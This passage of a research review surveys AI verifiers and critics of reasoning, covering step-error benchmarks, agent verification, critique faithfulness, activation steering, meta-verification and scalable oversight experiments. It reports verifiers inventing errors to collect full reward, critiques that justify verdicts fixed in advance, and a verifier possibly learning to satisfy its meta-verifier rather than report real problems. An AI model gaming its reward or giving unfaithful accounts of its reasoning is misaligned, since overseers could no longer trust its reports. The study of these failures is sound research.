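The trained verifiers in this study were all step classifiers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later tested generative verifiers on the easier task of judging whether a whole solution is sound. They scored each model by averaging the percentage of sound solutions it accepted and the percentage of flawed solutions it rejected. Their verifier trained on labels from Lean scored 72.8, and a separate version trained longer on different data scored 79.0. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, used as prompted judges, scored 86.0 and 85.5.

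These results don't show that verifier training beats good prompting. On the same measure, Pandit and colleagues had already reported 77.6 for Qwen3-8B without verifier training and 89.7 for GPT-5. The two studies used different prompts, so small differences between their scores mean little. But Qwen3-8B's score is another reason to doubt that the untrained Qwen3-4B's 37.1 reflects its ability.

Judging whole solutions also hides failures to locate the error. Qwen's 72B classifier rejected 78% of the flawed solutions but identified the first wrong step in only 28% of them.

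### Physics questions and programs

Khalifa and colleagues tested ThinkPRM on physics and programming without training it on either. The physics test had 86 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, and the programming test had 200 problems from LiveCodeBench. They again compared the 14B version with the classifier trained on all of PRM800K.

ThinkPRM's selections were right more often than the classifier's, by 8 percentage points in physics (about seven questions) and 4.5 points in programming (about nine programs). Suppose only one of the two verifiers led to the right answer on 15 of the physics questions, and it was ThinkPRM on 11 of them. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight. The physics lead was also measured with 32 solutions per question, the largest number tested, where the classifier's accuracy had dropped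 sharply.

Qwen's 7B mathematics classifier, trained on far more data, also did poorly at choosing programs, so the problem isn't limited to one classifier. ThinkPRM's small training set probably left most of the original model's knowledge of physics and programming intact. Training on 712,000 mathematics labels, by contrast, may have made the classifier's scores depend on features of mathematics solutions.

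Physics solutions resemble mathematics solutions in that the question and the earlier text contain most of what a verifier needs to judge a step. This is less true when the solver takes actions in the world.

### Finding an agent's first mistake

An AI agent works by calling tools, such as a search engine or a customer database, and reading the results. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks. The tasks come from HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts), GAIA (web research), BFCL (calling software functions) and τ²-Bench (customer service). Annotators labelled 8,509 steps as correct, wrong or neutral. Neutral steps were reasonable attempts that made little progress, such as opening a page that was unavailable.

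The main score is the percentage of runs in which the verifier finds the first wrong step or correctly reports that there is none. Unlike the ProcessBench score, it gives some credit to a verifier that approves everything, because many runs contain no error. The best of 20 prompted models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, scored 65.8. The models tended to label steps correct too often, and they had the most trouble with neutral steps. Whether a search was useful often depends on what the agent does with the results later. On the longest quarter of the runs, first-error scores fell by 11 to 22 points.

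Fan and colleagues used this benchmark to test TIPS, which rewards a verifier only for predicting the final outcome. They trained new verifiers on 2,905 agent runs from the same four sources, after removing tasks too similar to those in the benchmark. Because they didn't reuse the verifiers trained on mathematics, the results test the training method and not transfer from mathematics.

| Model | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | Average |
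|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.2 → 58.0 | 35.6 → 38.0 | 34.8 → 35.6 | 42.4 → 48.4 | 42.5 → 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.4 → 61.2 | 33.6 → 41.2 | 37.2 → 43.6 | 43.6 → 50.4 | 43.7 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 56.8 → 53.6 | 31.6 → 48.8 | 30.8 → 32.4 | 46.8 → 49.2 | 41.5 → 46.0 |

The 4B Thinking model gained 5.4 points here, compared with 24.9 on ProcessBench. Nearly all of the 8B model's gain came from GAIA. Its average gain on the other three sources was only 0.3 points, and its HotpotQA score fell by 3.2 points, or eight of 250 runs.

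Fan and colleagues' explanation is that an agent's success depends only loosely on its individual steps. This is easiest to see when the agent leaves something out. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight and refund the fare. The agent finds the booking, cancels the flight and ends the conversation. Every action it took was right, but the task failed because it never issued the refund. A verifier can learn from the outcome label that the run failed, but there is no clearly invalid action to find.

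In the benchmark's labels, 64.3% of the steps in failed BFCL runs are correct and 14.0% of the steps in successful HotpotQA runs are wrong, so a run's outcome is only loosely connected to whether its steps are correct. A proof can also fail because it overlooks a case, which leaves no concrete step to mark, according to Hard2Verify's instructions to annotators.

Omission can't explain every result, though. TIPS helped least on HotpotQA, even though failed runs there have the highest share of wrong steps (64.6%), which should make errors relatively easy to connect to the outcome. Some of those runs may depend on facts the agent never retrieved, and the verifier can't look them up.

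Even imperfect step labels can help a verifier choose among runs. Given eight attempts at each GAIA task, DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode chose a successful run 56.6% of the time when it judged only the outcome, and 64.2% when it also used its step labels. These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, in which case the difference would be four tasks.

### Checking a step against its sources

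When an agent answers a question by searching documents, a step can follow logically from the previous one but lack support in the documents. For example, an agent looking for a film director's birthplace may read that she worked in Lyon and write that she was born there. If she was in fact born in Lyon, an outcome label, which depends only on the final answer, will mark the attempt correct despite the unsupported step.

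In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a verifier to judge both the logic of each step and its support in the retrieved text. They sampled 16 search-and-answer runs for each of 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and the similar MuSiQue. QwQ-32B wrote a short critique and a verdict for every step, and they trained the verifier, an 8B model, to produce both. Unlike ThinkPRM's pipeline, this one had no human labels to filter the critiques. Claude Opus 4.7 checked 500 samples, and its agreement with QwQ was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

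To test the verifier, Kim and colleagues sampled 128 runs per question and chose an answer by vote, weighting each run by its lowest step score. The table shows how much the words of the chosen answer overlap with those of the reference answer. This measure is also called F1, but it is unrelated to the ProcessBench score. VersaPRM is a step verifier trained on many subjects.

| Selection | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | PopQA |
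|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 54.6 | 43.9 | 49.2 |
| Weighted by VersaPRM | 53.9 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Weighted by PRO-Step's verifier | 59.5 | 46.5 | 50.8 |

When VersaPRM or Qwen's 7B mathematics classifier picked the run with the highest score, results got worse as the number of runs grew, and were often worse than a plain vote among the runs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to runs that sound coherent but contain made-up facts.

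PRO-Step's advantage probably comes only partly from judging the evidence. Its verifier also trained on runs of the same kind, and its lead over the plain vote is largest on HotpotQA, one of the two sources of its training questions. The test included no generative verifier trained only on mathematics, so it doesn't show whether ThinkPRM's success in physics would extend to retrieval.

Kim and colleagues also used the verifier to train a 7B solver. They built a tree of possible next steps for each question and ranked the alternatives at each point by

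$$V(s) = \bar Q(s) + \alpha\,\hat r(s),$$

where $\bar Q(s)$ is the average value of the continuations explored from step $s$, $\hat r(s)$ is the verifier's verdict (1 or 0), and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the verdict. When two alternatives differed by enough, the pair became an example of a better and a worse step for direct preference optimisation, the method R-PRM used with pairs of critiques.

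The trained solver's answers exactly matched the reference 34.5% of the time, averaged over five question sets. A solver trained on pairs ranked only by the quality of the final answers scored 32.7%. The verifier helped most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it added 2.7 points, but it added only 0.2 on MuSiQue. Adding steps rewritten with the help of its critiques lowered the solver's score by an average of 10.7 points, because the rewritten steps did not resemble the way the solver normally searches and reasons.

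### A different rule for what counts as wrong

Checking one step at a time seems to carry over to other domains when the text contains what the verifier needs to judge the step. The rule for deciding which steps are wrong carries over less well. In mathematics, a false step usually invalidates the steps that depend on it, and ThinkPRM's training critiques stop at the first error. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that after marking one step wrong, ThinkPRM became more likely to mark later steps wrong too. This does little harm when an error ruins the rest of a proof, but a search agent often follows a poor query with a better one, which the verifier may wrongly reject.

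Kim and colleagues had QwQ keep judging steps after an error, so that a good second search could still count as correct. On 2,945 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, their trained solver missed the needed passage at first but found it later, and it answered 52.8% of these questions correctly. A verifier that marked every step after the first failed search as wrong would reject all of those runs.

AgentProcessBench uses a rule between these two. Steps that depend on a mistake count as wrong until the agent corrects it or moves on to something independent. When DeepSeek's reasoning model judged each step without this rule, its success in choosing among GAIA runs fell from 64.2% to 50.9%. With reasoning turned off, the same model did slightly better without the rule (52.8%) than with it (49.1%), perhaps because it couldn't reliably follow an error's consequences.

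Verifiers can learn such a rule from examples. Fan, Chen and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on 800 of their labelled runs, rewarding it for correct step labels. Its accuracy on the steps of the other 200 runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. This measure differs from the first-error score in the TIPS results, and the training and test runs may share tasks because five models attempted each task. Still, the gain suggests that a verifier can learn much from step labels in the new field that it can't learn from outcome labels.

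## Can the critique be believed?

Step labels are used to train a verifier which steps to reject, but they don't label the critique it writes before each verdict. The critique helps a reader decide whether to trust the verdict only if its statements are true and the verdict depends on them. A critique that doesn't meet both conditions is *unfaithful*.

### Five faults, and which ones verdict accuracy reveals

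The table shows five ways a critique can go wrong, using invented critiques of a solution to the zero-power problem. Step 1 of the solution correctly describes $5^{6431564}$ as a huge positive integer, but the conclusion in step 2, that the expression equals 1, is wrong.

| Fault | Example | Does verdict accuracy reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented error | The verifier rejects step 1, claiming that $5^{6431564}$ isn't an integer | Yes, if the test scores steps |
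| Missed error, excused with a plausible reason | It accepts step 2 because a positive integer to the power 0 is 1 | Yes |
| Right verdict for a wrong reason | It rejects step 2, claiming that $5^{6431564}$ is negative | No |
| Critique that contradicts its verdict | It notes that the base is 0, then accepts step 2 | Only if the verdict is the wrong part |
| Verdict reached before the critique | It leans towards rejecting step 2 before writing, then looks for a reason | No |

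The faults can overlap. If a critique invents an error in a step that is wrong for some other reason, it reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. A test that checks only the verdict on the whole solution also misses the invented error in step 1, because the solution is in fact wrong.

Software can find some contradictions without knowing the right verdict, by comparing the critique's conclusion with the label that follows. LeanPRM's training, for example, gives no reward when the step labels and the overall verdict disagree. Looping critiques that never reach a verdict are even easier to find. The third and fifth faults require someone to read the critique or look inside the model. Annotators read a small sample of TIPS critiques, and about one in five of those that located the error didn't explain it accurately.

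### Longer critiques invent more bugs

CriticGPT, the code critic that OpenAI introduced in 2024, was already inventing errors before anyone had built the step verifiers described here. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate its critiques on separate scales for whether they caught a known bug, whether they omitted anything serious, and whether they included invented bugs or trivial complaints. Longer critiques were better at catching known bugs and covering serious problems, but they included more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers warned that an invented bug could lead a person to make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

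They didn't eliminate this trade-off, but they made it adjustable. For each piece of code, they sampled 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{score} = r + c\,n,$$

where $r$ is the rating that a separate model predicted people would give, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $c$ is a constant. A larger $c$ favours critiques that raise more points, real or not.

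Unlike most later step verifiers, CriticGPT was trained on human ratings of the critiques themselves. To make rating easier, contractors first planted bugs in the code and described them. Raters agreed with each other more when they could compare a critique with such a description.

### Verdicts that come before their reasons

The fifth fault, that a critique may only justify a decision the model has already made, is the hardest to see in the text. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had noticed that mistaken critiques often seemed to do this, and in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* they looked for it inside the model. They studied step verifiers, mostly general Qwen models prompted to find the first wrong step. In one example, a step about bandages simplifies $(x - 16 + 100) - 25$ to $x + 44$ instead of $x + 59$. Qwen3-8B accepted it after repeating the story about bandages without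 redoing the arithmetic. In another, the model rejected a correct step over how to read a rectangle's two dimensions in a diagram, although the area was 20 square yards either way.

If the decision comes first, the model's internal state should differ before it starts writing about the step. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had the verifier critique each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times. They kept the solutions for which at least one critique missed the error and at least one located it. For each critique, they recorded the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers inside one layer of the network, at the blank line just before the paragraph about the faulty step. Subtracting the average state before a wrong acceptance from the average state before a right rejection gave a direction $d$, which they treated as "stricter". They then had the model critique new solutions and changed its hidden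 state $h$ at every blank line:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{h + \alpha d}{\lVert h + \alpha d \rVert}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the push, and the rest of the formula keeps the length of $h$ unchanged. The researchers call this *steering*. They built a "more lenient" direction the same way, using correct solutions.

On the MATH part of ProcessBench, steering Qwen3-8B in the strict direction reduced the number of flawed solutions it accepted as fully correct by 33.3%. Steering it in the lenient direction reduced wrong rejections of sound solutions by 56.5%. The critiques changed too. In the bandage example, the steered model wrote that −16 + 100 is 84 and gave the correct $x + 59$. The percentages are the best results from about 45 combinations of layer and strength, measured on the same problems, so they probably overstate the usual effect. Steering in either direction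 also tended to increase the opposite kind of mistake.

The experiment shows that the model's state before it writes a paragraph influences the verdict at the end. That verdict could still be well founded, because the model has already read the solution and may have detected the error before explaining it, as people often do. Writing the critique also seems to affect the verdict. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored much higher on ProcessBench when it wrote critiques than when it gave only labels, which would be hard to explain if every verdict were fixed in advance. GenPRM also changed its assessment partway through its critique of the step about $\cos 86^\circ$. The earlier state therefore probably has a strong influence on some steps and a weak one on others, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

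Zhou and colleagues turned the finding into a method called VerifySteer. Before the verifier writes a critique, a small network uses its hidden states for the problem and solution to predict whether the solution is correct. The software then steers the verifier towards strictness if the solution is probably wrong, or towards leniency if it is probably right. It intervenes only at blank lines where the hidden state doesn't already point in the desired direction. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the ProcessBench average from 69.9 to 72.3, about the same as a vote over four critiques, with a quarter of the computation. For FARE-20B, a verifier already fine-tuned on 2.5 million examples, the Hard2Verify score rose from 41.5 to 51.1. Based on the underlying percentages, the steered verifier located the error in 59 of 158 flawed solutions, up from 45.

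VerifySteer reduces missed and invented errors, but it makes the critique a less trustworthy explanation of the verdict. The small network's prediction comes before the critique and influences it, so VerifySteer partly makes the critique agree with an earlier judgement.

### When one verdict affects the next

A verifier that writes a single long critique also has its earlier verdicts in context when it judges each new step. This is probably why ThinkPRM tends to mark later steps incorrect once it has marked one incorrect. Khalifa and colleagues call this *step label interference* and attribute it to the model committing to a judgement too early, but they don't quantify it.

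It is hard to guess how often a verifier wrongly rejects steps that follow an error, because a step that builds on an error may also deserve to be marked wrong. The training data probably contributed to the problem, since critiques that stop at the first wrong step include no examples of accepting a sound step after an error. ProcessBench can't detect the problem because it scores only the first error.

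StepWiser avoids this kind of interference because it doesn't see its earlier critiques. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, such interference could be a source of the early lean, because the verifier's state before a paragraph also reflects everything it has written so far.

### When the critique is the only evidence

People rely on critiques most when no reference label exists for the reasoning. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) used a critic to judge whole solutions without such labels. A 7-billion-parameter solver wrote 16 solutions to each of 300 hard geometry problems and reached the right number at least once on 195 of them. For each of those 195, Yue and Qu chose one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 was shown one solution at a time, without being told whether its answer was right, and judged whether the reasoning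 followed from the given facts.

| Final answer | Supported | Refuted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 | 181 | 2 |
| Wrong | 0 | 195 | 0 |

If the critic's judgments are correct, 93% of the right answers rested on faulty reasoning. The errors it flagged included relations the solver had made up and theorems applied where the problem didn't meet their conditions.

Yue and Qu warn against reading the result as the share of valid solutions in general, because they selected the solutions for the audit and the verdicts are the critic's judgments, not proofs. About 12% of the refutations involved facts about the figure that the written description didn't fully settle, so the critic may have rejected some solutions wrongly. Even if all of those refutations were wrong and all concerned solutions with right answers, the critic would still have refuted 136 of the 195.

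A larger concern is that the critic refuted 376 of 390 solutions and may not have checked each one carefully. A second model agreed with 33 of the 34 verdicts it reviewed. People agreed with all 20 they reviewed, but 12 of those were the "supported" verdicts and only eight were refutations. With so few refutations reviewed, the error rate among such refutations could still be about 30%. The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust the solver's reasoning, but only a rough idea of how often the critic's reasoning is right.

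### Judges that pick the right answer for poor reasons

The most detailed measurements of models' reasons come from studies of judges that compare two answers to a general request, not from studies of step verifiers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons for which people had explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and another model checked how many of those points a judge's reasons matched, counting each reason for at most one point. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of human points matched.

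One request was for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human experts preferred response B and made four points: A left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 matched three of the four points and checked the slogans against the character limit. o3-mini matched none of the points, praised B's emoji and took B's heading, "Under 100 Characters", as a sign that B met the limit.

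Across the whole test, the two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of the human experts' points. Rationale consistency is a weaker test than checking whether the reasons are true, because it measures agreement with the experts, and a judge can give a true reason that they didn't mention.

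Wang and colleagues then trained judges by reinforcement learning and rewarded them only for choosing the preferred response. Their choices improved, but rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Carefully comparing two responses takes more text than praising one, and the reward was the same for both. The TIPS reward had a similar effect on the step judgements of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

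Pairwise judges are probably more prone to this fault than step verifiers, because a judge comparing two answers has an even chance of guessing right, while a step verifier has to find the first error among eight or nine steps.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the reward for the choice by a reward for the reasons:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{right choice}] \times \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k.$$

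$H$ is the number of human points. For the reason in position $k$ of the judge's list, $m_k$ is 1 if it matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons each match a different one, the second factor is $(1 + \tfrac{2}{3})/4 = 0.42$. Putting both matching reasons at the top would raise it to 0.50.

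With this reward, rationale consistency rose to 37.2%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The judges also made better choices, with the larger one averaging 84.6% on two tests of pairwise judging, compared with 80.3% after training on choices alone. When Wang and colleagues used the two judges to train a chatbot, the one with better reasoning led to higher creative writing scores, 69.1% against 62.0%.

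Both factors are necessary. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the judge wrote good reasons but gave verdicts that conflicted with them, which is the fourth fault. The formula also does not penalize a false reason at the end of the list if the matching reasons come earlier.

STEP-GRM supervises the separate judgements that lead to the choice. Its judge also compares two answers. It lists criteria such as accuracy or clarity, marks the better answer or a tie on each one, and then picks a winner. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, point out that such a judge can choose a winner first and then rate it better on every criterion. To prevent this, they trained a small separate model, the *probe*, which is given the two answers and a single criterion but not the judge's overall preference, so it can't copy that preference. Training rewards the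 judge for each criterion on which it agrees with the probe and for the right final choice. It also uses reference lists of criteria to teach the judge what to look for.

Before reinforcement learning, the judge agreed with judgements derived from human feedback on 58.6% of individual criteria. Rewarding only the final choice lowered this to 54.3%, even though the final choices improved. Agreement was 65.8% with the full method but only 56.5% without the probe's reward, so most of the gain came from the probe. A weakness of the probe is that it learned from a larger model's judgements. Chen and colleagues kept those judgements only if the final preference was right, a filter that doesn't check the individual criteria.

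*EnGRICH* also deals with pairwise judges, and it makes a small number of human critiques go further. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preferred answer. From the first group, they trained one model to list the points that a good critique should cover and another to compare a critique with the list. The second model marks each point as a match, missing or incorrect. If $m$ points match, $u$ are missing and $e$ are incorrect, the critique's quality is

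$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique with three matches, one missing point and one incorrect point scores 0.67. Leaving out the incorrect point instead of misstating it would raise the score to 0.75, so the scoring penalizes a false statement more than an omission. A wrong choice earns 0 and a right one earns 1 plus a multiple of $q$, so a good critique can't make up for a wrong choice.

The marks also help when every sampled critique reaches the wrong choice and comparing them would otherwise give no training signal. The judge receives the points that one of its critiques missed or misstated, but not the right answer, and generates a new critique. If the new critique reaches the right choice, it replaces the old one. Li and colleagues trained two models and report that both improved on all seven benchmarks compared with an outcome-only reward and two earlier ways of using human critiques.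 The formula has a gap here too. It counts only the points on the list, so an invented flaw unrelated to them doesn't lower $q$.

### Training a model to check critiques

In mathematics, a checker can determine whether the error named in a critique exists without comparing the critique with a human one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this *meta-verification* in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their verifier reads a whole proof, describes any problems it finds, and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. They first trained it by reinforcement learning to match experts' scores, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between the two scores. They noticed that the verifier could get the full reward on a flawed proof by inventing a problem and giving the right score.

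They then had experts rate the verifier's critiques, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. With these ratings they trained a meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the critique and writes its own assessment before giving a rating. The verifier's new reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

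Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0. A critique that scores it 0 but cites a made-up gap used to earn the full reward, but now earns nothing if the meta-verifier detects that the gap doesn't exist. A critique that identifies the real gap but scores the proof 0.5 earns half the reward.

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate. The table compares this result with results from the two pairwise methods whose papers report the quality of their reasons. Each row uses a different measure, so values can be compared only within a row.

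| Method | What it judges | Measure of the reasons | Reward for verdicts only | Reward for reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | two answers | share of human points matched | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| STEP-GRM | two answers | accuracy on single criteria | 54.3% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | whole proofs | meta-verifier's rating | 0.85 | 0.96 |

None of the three deals with a verifier that labels every step. The idea should apply there too, since a critique of one step makes a narrower claim than a critique of a whole proof. But a developer would need ratings of step critiques to train the checker.

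### Who checks the meta-verifier?

The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the meta-verifier that gave these ratings also supplied the reward during training. The verifier may have learned to report only real problems, or it may have learned to describe problems in a way that the meta-verifier accepts, just as solvers learn to exploit their verifiers. Experts could tell which happened by rating the new critiques without the meta-verifier's help, but Shao and colleagues don't report such a test for the 0.96 figure.

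People supplied the first ratings, but in the last two rounds of training the software labelled new proofs by itself. It sampled many critiques of each proof, and several meta-verifications of every critique that reported a problem. A critique counted as valid if most of its meta-verifications confirmed it. The proof got the lowest score that any critique had given, provided that enough critiques with that score were valid. If no critique reported a valid problem, the proof got 1. The software discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues say that checks showed good agreement with experts, but give no figure.

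This procedure protects against invented errors better than against missed ones. If every critique overlooks a gap, the meta-verifier has nothing to examine, the proof gets a perfect label, and the next verifier trains on that label. Experts judged that the finished system fully solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These results make it unlikely that its verification was badly wrong overall, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

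### Is a critique easier to check than a solution?

Meta-verification helps most if checking a critique is easier than finding the errors in the solution. Shao and colleagues say that checking is easier, and that models need fewer examples to learn to do it. This is plausible for a critique that reports a specific error. To check the claim that step 2 of the zero-power solution confuses the base with the exponent, a reader only has to look at one line. But checking a critique that finds no errors means checking the whole solution again. Specific claims can be hard to check too. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because contractors can struggle to confirm obscure claims in a critique.

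Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested recursive critique on 32 people with university degrees, using 64 multiple-choice questions per exam subject. Some participants answered a question directly. Others saw two earlier answers, then wrote a critique and chose their own answer. Others saw two answers and two critiques before choosing. On school mathematics, accuracy was 66.3% at the first stage, 82.5% at the second and 90.6% at the third, with about 15 minutes per question at every stage.

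The later participants benefited from earlier work, so the fair comparison is with a vote that uses the same total effort. Voting over direct answers scored 81.8% and voting over critiques scored 86.6%. Critiques of critiques beat the vote over critiques by 4 points, or two to three questions. In the other four subjects, that advantage ranged from nothing to 2.6 points. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that reading critiques helps people reach the right conclusion. It doesn't measure how well they detect a false critique, because participants were choosing an answer rather than judging whether a critique was true.

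In another part of the study, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the answers and critiques. On harder mathematics questions, people were right 43.8% of the time alone, 68.8% after reading the model's answers and 70.3% after also reading its critiques. With a further layer of critiques, accuracy fell to 65.6%, a difference of three questions. Wen and colleagues also found that when models did all the judging, the models were notably weak at critiquing critiques, which is what a meta-verifier has to do. Training on expert ratings may fix this, but a model that is only prompted may not be good enough.

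Whether a critique helps also depends on how the model reading it uses it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model wrote an answer to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. Another copy of that model acted as the critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two.

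Two conditions separated these groups. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to test the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the judge checked less itself when given a critique. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairings, this is more a hypothesis than a rule. A weaker meta-verifier could still be useful, but only if it does some checking of its own.

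### Do people notice bad reasoning?

The same question applies to human readers. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied it in moral reasoning, which is very different from checking mathematics. The researchers showed each of 800 online workers a picture and a short description of a social situation, with a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted a made-up detail. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system.

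| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 2.2 |

Participants noticed about two thirds of the contradictions and made-up details, but missed most of the omissions. They had been asked to look for errors, so casual readers might notice fewer. When participants agreed with the system's verdict, they trusted the system more and were less likely to report an error.

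Readers were also less likely to report an error when the text used words such as "clearly" and "definitely". The odds were about 40% lower than with neutral wording, while trust in the system hardly changed.

If these results carry over to critiques of mathematics, readers would notice a critique contradicting itself more often than skipping the step with the mistake. They could also have an advantage over the workers, since an invented arithmetic error is easy to disprove and a moral judgement often isn't. Park and colleagues gave models the same reasoning to check and found a similar pattern, with omissions again the hardest to detect. A model that screens critiques before people read them could therefore miss the same ones that people miss.
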